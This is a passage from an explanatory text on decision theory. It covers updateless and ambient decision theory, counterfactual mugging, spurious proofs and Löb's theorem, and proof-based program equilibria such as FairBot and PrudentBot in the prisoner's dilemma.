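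UDT 1.0 can fail even when the options aren't tied. LessWrong's overview *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. She gets nothing if a simulation shows that she would have chosen differently on the other result. If she thinks it more than two thirds likely that she would have chosen $10 there, a UDT 1.0 agent chooses $10 here as well. A UDT 1.1 agent compares policies and always takes the $20. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a similar game with red and green buttons in *Understanding Trust*. They note that the problem disappears if the agent can't tell which of the two decisions she is facing, because a single output then determines both.

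The repair is simple only if the agents share their code and preferences. Two programs with different code might list the same policies in a different order and break the tie in opposite ways. Dai suspected that reasoning about such correlations might never be enough for agents with different preferences to reach a fair outcome.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the world-program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's output, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The program then runs the agent and pays her. She observes the same thing whether the box is full or empty, so she has only two policies, one-boxing and two-boxing. The formula gives them the same values as EDT and TDT do, so she one-boxes.

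If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see the second box either full or empty, which gives four possible policies. These are their values in the version used earlier for FDT, where a 99% accurate predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
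| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |

The second policy is best, so a UDT agent who sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind, as an FDT agent does. Agents who update on seeing a full box take both boxes, but the predictor leaves that box empty for them 99% of the time.

The best policy depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. Suppose she fills the second box only if she expects the agent to take it alone whether it is full or empty, and she is still right 99% of the time. One-boxing in both cases is then worth $990,000 on average, while taking both boxes only when the second is empty is worth $10,990. The UDT agent therefore one-boxes in both cases, which means that one time in a hundred it will see that the second box is empty, take it anyway, and leave behind the $1,000 in the other box.

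### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had published a harder case in *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009. An agent knows that Omega is honest and can predict her. Omega tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails.

She gains nothing by paying, because the coin has already landed and Omega will never return. She couldn't have committed to paying in advance, because she first hears of the game after the toss. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin lands tails in almost every branch of a quantum multiverse, so that she can't take comfort in the thought that a copy of her won in another branch.

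Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A UDT agent therefore pays. Dai wrote the game as a short program and observed that the agent would have to examine how Omega makes its predictions. At these stakes, Omega does not need to be very accurate. Paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance that Omega forecasts payment by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is $100.

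An agent who updates sets the probability of tails to 1. Paying would then cost her $100 and refusing would cost nothing, so she refuses. CDT and EDT agents both refuse, although they would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to the overview on LessWrong, a CDT agent would commit to paying only before Omega examined her, since no later commitment could affect the forecast, while an EDT agent would still commit after the examination, but not after she learned how the coin had landed.

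TDT's answer is less clear. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls it undefined and reports Yudkowsky's argument that an agent who expects Omega to return should pay to improve her chances in the next round. That argument doesn't apply to Nesov's game, which happens once. If the TDT agent conditions on tails before she sets the output of her computation, she should refuse. Her graph correctly represents Omega's prediction as depending on that output, but the prediction can earn her money only on heads, and she has already given heads zero probability. FDT agents pay because the FDT formula does not condition on observations.

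Updating causes problems for different reasons in the cases of the transparent boxes and Omega's coin. In the first, the agent's response to a full box changes how likely she is to see one. In the second, the coin determines whether Omega asks her for money, but her response to being asked changes what she receives if Omega doesn't ask. Demski and colleagues divide the expected utility of a response into branches, one for each observation, weighted by their probabilities. If the response has a negligible effect on the probabilities and on the value of the other branches, a UDT agent acts as though she had updated, which is why she gave the ordinary answer about the urn.

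### Paying for a world that is not actual

The main objection to UDT is that the agent pays for the sake of a world she knows is not actual. Nesov raised it himself, describing the payer as having "no real benefit from it, only counterfactual benefit" and asking whether this was an example of winning. *On Functional Decision Theory* applies the same standard to the transparent boxes. Schwarz considers it rational to take both because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million.

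One reader made the objection more vivid by raising the stakes. In this version, Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people, but would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. If that explanation is valuable enough, a policy of agreeing looks excellent before the coin is tossed, yet the murders would benefit nobody who exists.

Another reader replied by imagining that Omega appears and says it would have given you $10,000, but found that you would have refused to pay $100 on tails. You would regret not being the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person you have to pay when Omega asks. A causal theorist will reply, as she does about binding oneself in Newcomb's problem, that a disposition can be worth having before the toss without being worth acting on afterwards.

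In a more ordinary story, a neighbour buys you a $100 lottery ticket while you are out. Only two tickets are left and one will win $10,000, so the ticket is worth $5,000 when he buys it. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Several readers thought you should pay him, but one of them pointed out that you will go on living next to him, and repaying him encourages him to do you similar favours. Paying Omega brings no such future benefit, so the story only weakly supports paying Omega.

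A symmetrical version of the game provides a better argument. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. Agents who pay in both cases gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and agents who refuse in both gain nothing. Concern for the other branch therefore makes the agent richer in the actual world. An updating agent might also pay if she believes she will decide the same way in both cases, but raising the price on tails to $200 would weaken the link between the two decisions. Still, a causal theorist can treat this game as a prisoner's dilemma between two possible selves, in which each chooses rationally and both do badly. And in Nesov's original game, the agent who pays on tails certainly loses $100.

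Some defenders of UDT reject the special status that the objection gives to the actual world. *another attempt to explain udt* describes the agent as all her copies at once. Her decision affects a heads-universe and a tails-universe of equal weight, and finding out which one she is in changes neither the effects nor the weights. Demski and colleagues compare this to utilitarianism among one's possible selves, where the tails-self gives up a little so that the heads-self can gain a lot. The comparison makes the advice easier to understand, but it also shows that UDT requires the agent to care about selves outside the actual world. Someone who wants money only in the actual world could accept every calculation and still see no reason to pay.

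The overview on LessWrong compares the dispute to carrying out a threat. Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount anyway. Retaliating now would take effort and gain her nothing, so under standard game theory she should let it go, although under the same theory Bob would not steal from someone certain to retaliate. Under UDT, Alice should retaliate if people rarely steal from those who retaliate. Many people find revenge easier to understand than paying Omega, but the two cases have the same structure, since Alice's deterrent has already failed in the actual world.

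A more conciliatory reply, in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, presents the same choices as cooperation with one's past self. On this account, the reason to pay is something like loyalty to a bargain the earlier self would have wanted, and it does not come from decision theory. A causal theorist could accept that such loyalty is admirable or useful without changing her view of instrumental rationality.

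Causal theorists can sometimes recommend paying without giving up CDT. If Omega forecasts by running a simulation, the agent who hears the request may be the simulated one. Suppose she gives this a probability of one half and cares how much money the real agent has. If she is simulated, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000, and if she is real, it costs $100. The expected gain is again $4,950, so CDT recommends paying. This argument works only if Omega's method could produce someone in her position, so it fails if Omega forecasts by proving something about her code.

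### Stability and the choice of prior

A UDT agent does not need to bind herself, because she already acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. This should make her more stable than the CDT agent who rewrites her own decision procedure at the first opportunity. Demski and colleagues tried to prove this, and they present their results as mathematical sketches. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent who has them is not motivated to change them.

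Their theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that the utility of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy in which the agent rewrites herself, another produces the same behaviour without any rewriting. The two are therefore equally good, so she never strictly prefers to rewrite herself. The authors find this unsatisfying, since an agent who chooses her whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose decisions she can't foresee.

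UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it needs stronger assumptions. One version of the proof assumes that the agent faces no coordination problems like the one the two copies face. In another, she can reason that her future acts will follow the UDT 1.0 rule without knowing what they will be. Each self-modification can then change only one response, and she must judge the value of her best future act as well as if she already knew which act it was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

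Stability is also worth little if the agent keeps acting on bad beliefs. Readers of Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p, and otherwise Omega, who then tosses its coin. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) in expectation, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so she should choose to pay only if p is below about 33%. A strictly updateless agent gives No-mega the weight it had in her prior even after she meets Omega, when it seems natural to ignore No-mega. One reader asked why she should use that prior instead of her current beliefs.

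Demski and colleagues show that whether the agent should pay can depend on how the predictor reasons. In their variant, she should use evidence about the coin to the extent that Omega does. Omega asks her for $10 if the coin lands tails and pays her up to $100 if it lands heads. She initially considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and Omega shows her some practice tosses before the one that counts. Suppose all ten land tails, so that she gives tails a probability of 11/12. If Omega considers only what she would do after seeing those ten tosses, she should refuse, because paying is worthwhile only if the probability of tails is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything she might have seen, and pays her on heads in proportion to how often she would have given up the $10, she should pay despite the evidence.

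Choosing a policy helps with evidence about coins but not with what an agent learns by thinking. An agent with limited computing power starts with nearly arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, including about what follows from her own policy, so acting on commitments she would have made then could be disastrous. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to behave as though she had updated on her later reasoning whenever that is advantageous. They have not worked out how, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking.

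UDT 1.1 also requires far too much computation to run as stated. An agent who makes ten yes-or-no observations, and chooses between two acts after each one, could face any of 2,046 histories, so she has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to compare, a number with more than 600 digits. The overview on LessWrong lists a 2024 series by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor on UDT 1.01, a version that needs less computation. UDT 1.01 goes back to choosing one act at a time, and Diffractor looks for kinds of environment in which those choices still produce a good policy. Some restriction is unavoidable, because a world could reward a single policy and punish all the others, and no shortcut would find that policy. Diffractor also attributes the slow progress on UDT to how earlier work used the prior. That work put everything the agent needed to know about her predictors into the prior without explaining how she could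 learn it.

By September 2023, Dai thought that UDT showed decision theory to be "more puzzling than ever", in the words of a post title listed in *Updateless Decision Theory*. His original agent could read her own source code and treat her decisions as well-defined mathematical problems. Humans can't, and he did not know how they should reason about the correlations between their decisions and other people's. He also left open what an agent should suppose to be true when she considers an output that she will not give.

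## How does ambient decision theory prove that one-boxing is better?

Dai left his UDT agent's "mathematical intuition" unexplained, and ambient decision theory (ADT) replaces it with proof. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes ADT as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs. The agent looks for proofs that a given output leads to a given payoff, then returns the output with the highest proven payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the proofs are short and favour one-boxing. It is harder to ensure that the agent acts on those proofs rather than on misleading but logically valid ones.

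### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev set out the basic model in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, building on an idea of Nesov's. The world is a program, world(), which takes no input and returns a number, the agent's utility. The agent is another program, agent(), which world() runs whenever something depends on the agent's choice. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent has the source code of both, so it faces no uncertainty about the facts. If an output of 1 means one-boxing and 2 means two-boxing, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

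```
def world():
    transparent = 1000
    if agent() == 1:          # the forecast
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
    if agent() == 1:          # the choice
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + transparent
```

The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". When the search ends, it finds the largest u in any statement it has proved and returns the matching a. The search goes as follows:

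1. Suppose agent() = 1. The forecast is then 1, so the opaque box holds $1,000,000. The choice is also 1, so world() returns 1,000,000.
2. Suppose agent() = 2. The opaque box is then empty and the agent takes both boxes, so world() returns 1,000.
3. The larger payoff belongs to output 1, so the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

Both proofs use only the fact that a deterministic program without inputs returns the same output every time it runs, so they don't depend on how agent() works. The agent does not consider the $1,001,000 that tempts two-boxers, because getting it would require agent() to return 1 the first time it runs and 2 the second.

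One of the two suppositions is false, and a conditional with a false premise is vacuously true, meaning that it is true whatever its conclusion. Since the agent in fact returns 1, it is true that two-boxing leads to $1,000, but also that it leads to nothing, or to $5,000,000. Slepnev explains that the algorithm still works because the agent acts on the statement with the largest payoff, and so makes its premise true. If the axioms are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true, the agent must then receive the payoff in that statement. It could not have proved that two-boxing pays $5,000,000, because it would then have two-boxed and received $1,000.

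For the same reason, the agent can't prove during its search that one of its options is impossible. If it proved early on that it would not two-box, it could go on to prove that two-boxing pays $5,000,000, and would then two-box. Slepnev uses this to explain the word "could". A deterministic program may have its full source code and still treat each option as open, because it can't prove which one it will take before it has finished deciding.

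### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Nesov (2010) named ADT in *Controlling Constant Programs* and addressed how an agent could control the output of world(). Since world() has no inputs, its output is as fixed as the product of 678 and 987. Nesov's answer is that the agent doesn't know this output and usually can't work out in advance whether "agent() = 1" is true, but it can make that statement true by returning 1. Doing so also settles whatever follows from the statement, including what world() returns.

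An agent can control parts of world() that never run agent(), as Nesov's second version of the program shows. In that version, the forecast comes from a different program, agent2(), which always returns the same output as agent() but may be written completely differently. An agent that can prove that the two programs agree will derive the same payoffs as before and one-box. If it instead assumed that it controlled only the calls to agent(), it would treat the forecast as fixed and find, as a CDT agent does, that two-boxing adds $1,000.

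Nesov therefore prefers to let the agent work out from the code what its choice affects, rather than give it a list. He calls the agent's control "ambient" because it can operate from anywhere in the world program. This is one answer to a question TDT and FDT leave open, which is where to draw the arrows from the agent's output in the graph. An ADT agent has no graph, and it takes a forecast into account if it can prove what the forecast would be given each of its outputs.

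If every call to agent() is visible in the code, the problem doesn't require a search for proofs. A reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that one could run the program with each call replaced by 1, run it again with 2, and compare the results. Slepnev agreed that his method added little beyond the ability to recognise programs like agent2(). He had mainly wanted to show that an agent with perfect self-knowledge can still consider what would happen if it acted differently.

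Because the agent relies on proofs, it can also deal with only some kinds of predictor. It can handle a known error rate of 1%, because world() can return the average payoff for each output. But if the agent knows only that the predictor has been right 990 times out of 1,000, as a human facing a predictor would, it has no theorem that connects the forecast to its output.

A causal theorist can accept both of the agent's theorems and still insist on holding the forecast fixed. Slepnev's model adds to the case for one-boxing by giving a precise procedure that reaches it without a hand-drawn graph or the assumption that choices affect the past.

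### The choice between $5 and $10

Slepnev's first algorithm is safe if it finds the ordinary proofs before its time runs out. But nothing in the world program determines what the length limit should be. An agent could instead stop at the first payoff it proves for each act. Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) describes how this could go wrong in Newcomb's problem. If the agent first proves that one-boxing pays nothing and that two-boxing pays $1,000, it two-boxes. Because it does not one-box, the first statement is vacuously true, so the agent misses out on the million dollars without believing anything false.

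Proofs like this are called spurious. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how a sound formal system can produce one even in a trivial choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent gets whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of what each choice pays. If it finds one in which the $5 bill pays more, it takes the $5 bill. Otherwise it takes the $10 bill. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 bill it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 bill it gets $0".

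1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it.
2. According to P, the $5 bill pays more, so the agent takes it.
3. P is then true. Its first half is true because the agent gets $5, and its second half is vacuously true because the agent does not take the $10 bill.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5 bill.

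Giving the agent more time does not help, because it only becomes more certain to find the proof. Demski and Garrabrant concede that the example is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $10 bill only by default. If it instead acted on the shortest proof of what both bills pay, it would take the $10 bill, because the ordinary proof is very short.

That protection is fragile, as Slepnev pointed out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. If the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the ordinary proof has to include the whole calculation. The spurious proof can leave it out because it depends on the agent not taking the $10 bill, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

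The same post describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and takes the action it shows to be best. The other program looks only for a proof that the worse option is best. Such a proof exists, by reasoning like that in the five steps above, so the program finds it. The agent confirms that the proof is valid and takes $5 instead of $10. Someone who chose which proofs to show such an agent could therefore control its actions without deceiving it.

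According to *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), the problem arises only if the agent can prove that it would find a spurious proof, if one exists, before any other proof about the same act. This requires the agent to know a good deal about the order in which it searches. If every agent could prove that about itself, the agent in the example could also prove that it takes the $10 bill, and its axioms would be inconsistent.

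People don't seem to have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows she will take the $10 bill may believe something strange about taking the $5 bill, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. That belief does no harm, because she still expects less money from the $5 bill. The agent in the example has an equally strange belief about the better option, and it never finds out that the belief is wrong because it never takes the $10 bill.

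### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev published a repair in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on his work with Nesov. He gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No real computer can do this for all programs. With the oracle, the agent can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, so it no longer needs a limit. The proofs are in a formal system, S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent then follows three steps:

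1. If S proves that the agent will not do a certain act, it does that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, it finds a payoff that S proves would follow from the act. If it can't find one for every act, it gives up.
3. It does the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. If S proved that the agent would not one-box, the agent would one-box, and S would have proved something false. If S is sound, it therefore contains no proof that the agent will avoid any of its options, so the agent never has to carry out this seemingly self-destructive threat. Two lemmas then show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

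The first lemma is that S proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing leads to $1,000. The proofs are the two short ones given earlier, which rely only on the code of the world program.

The second lemma is that S proves no other payoff for either act. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing leads to $42. It would then prove that one-boxing leads to both $42 and $1,000,000, which is contradictory, so it would prove that the agent does not one-box. By the first step, the agent would then one-box at once, making that theorem false. Since S is sound, it cannot prove that one-boxing leads to $42. The same argument rules out every other wrong payoff for either act.

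The agent therefore finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box. The same argument applies to the two bills. If S proved that taking the $10 bill pays nothing, it would also prove that the agent does not take that bill, and the agent would then take it.

In reply to a reader, Slepnev agreed that S can't prove the second lemma. If it could, S could also prove, by the rest of the argument, that the agent one-boxes. S would then prove that the agent does not two-box, which would make the agent two-box. Someone who assumes that S is sound can easily predict the agent, but S cannot prove its own soundness. The model also gives a clear meaning to the "best" act for a deterministic agent, because if S proves that an act is best, the agent always does it.

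Nesov showed how to do without the oracle in simple cases. Suppose the ordinary proofs are at most L steps long. If there were also a spurious proof about some action, no longer than L, the two together would yield a proof, a little over 2L steps long, that the agent doesn't take that action. So before it considers payoffs, the agent can check all proofs up to that length and take any action that one of them shows it won't take. This requires someone to know L in advance. A reader added that a longer check changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the proofs about it. That doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, where the ordinary proofs don't depend on how the agent works.

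Benson-Tilsen proved that something like playing chicken is unavoidable for a simple class of agents. These agents have an oracle, know the order of their own search, and stop at the first payoff they can prove for each act. If such an agent could prove that it avoids an act, it could prove any payoff for the act, so it would settle on whichever payoff it tested first. Suppose it tests $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. It then settles on those payoffs and takes the $5 bill. If it instead tests $1,000 first for the $10 bill, a proof that it avoids that bill would lead it to settle on $1,000 and take the bill. So no such proof can exist, and the agent goes on to find the true payoff.

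Starting the search for every act with a figure at least as high as any possible payoff has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen showed that this is the only search order guaranteed to give the best result when the agent does not know what each act pays. He found this unsatisfying because the agent protects itself by deliberately limiting its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule.

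### Proof, probability and later work

Because a UDT agent's mathematical intuition works with probabilities, it can in principle deal with predictors about whom nothing is provable. But an intuition that gives high probabilities only to true statements can still lead the agent to a bad choice, as a reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* showed with an example. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2, but the intuition assigns a 99% probability to each of two statements, that output 1 leads to 1 and that output 2 leads to 5. The agent returns 2, which makes both statements true, the first vacuously because the agent does not return 1.

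Requiring proof is stricter than requiring truth, because S proves the false-looking claim about output 1 only if it can also prove that the agent avoids that output. But the agent that takes the $5 bill acts on a proof, so provability is not enough without a rule such as playing chicken. An agent that uses probabilities still needs such a rule, because if it is certain it will not do something, it can't calculate the expected utility of doing it, as with EDT's formula. Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that immediately does anything to which it assigns a probability of zero. In the leading framework of the time for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this rule might ensure only that each act has an infinitesimal probability.

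Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own hardware does not help much either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure that it faces the two bills can still go wrong in the usual way when it reasons about that case. They think it is more promising to have the agent act at random occasionally, at moments it can't foresee. It would then sometimes take the $10 bill and learn that it pays $10.

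This remedy fails where other agents make predictions. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, so the agent could learn that theft is profitable, although the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a settled policy of stealing. Much the same would happen in Newcomb's problem if the predictor couldn't foresee the random choices. An agent that normally two-boxes would find an empty box each time it one-boxed at random, and so would learn to keep two-boxing. A similar problem came up in the discussion of the oracle model, where random errors remove spurious proofs as intended only if all copies of the agent make the same error at the same time, which is unrealistic.

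Scott Garrabrant conjectured informally that the length of proofs might separate the genuine consequences of an act from the spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while act 2 yields 5. The agent does act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 yields 10. Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 seems better. But Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The agent therefore finds no proof that act 1 yields 10, and does act 2.

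Arithmetic even proves that act 1 would pay 0. The agent would do act 1 only if arithmetic had proved that it pays 10, in which case arithmetic would also prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. This proof differs from the earlier kind of spurious proof because arithmetic can't prove that the agent avoids act 1. The case suggests that even a proof with no vacuous step can give the wrong answer about an act the agent does not take.

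In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed as an open problem how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took an action it can prove it won't take. They suspect that the question looks easy only because we see decision problems from outside. When we describe the choice between the bills, we leave a gap in the world where the agent goes and can imagine different agents filling it, but an agent inside the world sees no such gap.

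Some later work studies what an agent can consistently believe about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, because Löb's theorem then applies to them. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem. An agent using either logic would still need a rule for comparing acts it will not perform.

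The proof-based approach has had more success with games between programs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) treat a dilemma in which the players exchange source code as an analogue of Newcomb's problem. Their programs cooperate if they can prove certain statements about each other. Löb's theorem, which leads the agent above to take $5 instead of $10, helps these programs cooperate.

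## What can agents gain by showing each other their code?

Suppose that each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other and then cooperates or defects. The payoffs are again 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Unlike a move in the ordinary game, a player's program can affect how the other side responds, so with some pairs of programs, both cooperate and neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

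Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. Let u₁(p, q) be the first player's payoff when she submits program p and the second player submits q. The pair (p*, q*) is a program equilibrium if

u₁(p*, q*) ≥ u₁(p, q*) for every program p

and the same holds for the second player. This applies a standard idea from game theory, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only her own choice. The one difference is that the players choose programs instead of moves.

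### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s.

The same method can support very unequal outcomes. Suppose the first player's program defects half the time and the second player's always cooperates, but each defects if the opponent's code differs from the code specified for it. The first player averages 4 and the second 1.5. Neither gains by switching programs, because the other's program would then defect and leave her with at most 1. More generally, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) reports Tennenholtz's proof that a program equilibrium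 can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the other could hold her down to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

These equilibria are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs would defect if one copy had an added comment, or if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. So the players must agree on the exact text beforehand. They could instead list several acceptable programs, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, object that the programmers would still have to anticipate one another.

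### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would look at what the opponent does, not at how its code is written. FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

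Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although a rule of sharing with those who would share with you is consistent with both mutual sharing and mutual refusal, as Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. The result is not obvious. Each FairBot seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and reports that all of them either predicted defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

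Critch's proof uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement. This is surprising, because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove that its proofs can be trusted, whatever the statement. He gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

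The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then p is true", where p is the statement. Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can verify that proof and combine this fact with L to prove p. By assumption, p is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, p is true, which is equivalent to L. The system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves L. It can then verify that L has a proof, and so it proves p.

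Take two versions of FairBot, whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If B has a proof, the first program finds it and cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, if A has a proof, B is true.
2. Suppose the combined statement "A and B" has a proof. Then A and B each have a proof.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. So if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
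4. Arithmetic can prove all this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 1 instead of 3. The two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, search for proofs in different formal systems.

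The result depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also consider a reversed version of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. The same argument, with cooperation and defection swapped, shows that this program defects against a copy of itself.

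They also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its reverse. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes both tests, but a program that always cooperates fails the second, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5.

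PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for that second test, the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, it must prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, because every statement can be proved in an inconsistent system. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot has to assume it.

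The following table gives the row program's payoff.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A program's unconditional cooperation doesn't oblige FairBot to cooperate in return, because the payoffs should already include any concern for the other player. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a woman with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting her friends. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks she owes it to the virus to spread it.

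FairBot's leniency is also a strategic weakness. Among FairBots, an unconditional cooperator does as well as the FairBots do, so nothing stops such programs from becoming common, and defectors can then profit from them. Glass describes the same weakness in a related game. PrudentBot, by contrast, defects against unconditional cooperators, which get nothing when they meet it.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. The same paper describes a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot gets 1 against TrollBot, while an unconditional cooperator gets 3. As with decision theories, any claim that one program is best must exclude opponents like this, and the paper leaves open how to do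 so.

### Proofs of limited length

Like the agent with a halting oracle, FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, so Critch studied a version that checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't cover this version, because the proof that the opponent cooperates might be longer than k characters.

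Critch proved a version of the theorem for bounded proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that FairBot with a proof limit of k characters cooperates with a copy of itself, and f(k) is k. This grows fast enough because writing down k takes only about log k characters, and on reasonable assumptions the rest of the proof grows no faster. Two copies therefore cooperate once k is large enough. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs, provided each searches through longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer.

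The search is still impractical because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. Glass thinks it is hopeless to verify the behaviour of general programs written by an adversary.

PrudentBot faces a further difficulty because it has to prove that some of its opponents' proof searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search up to k characters fails can itself take more than k characters. Whether such a proof fits within the limit can depend on an unsolved problem about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be. As a result, nobody yet knows which programs will cooperate in some pairs of bounded programs.

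### Simulating the opponent

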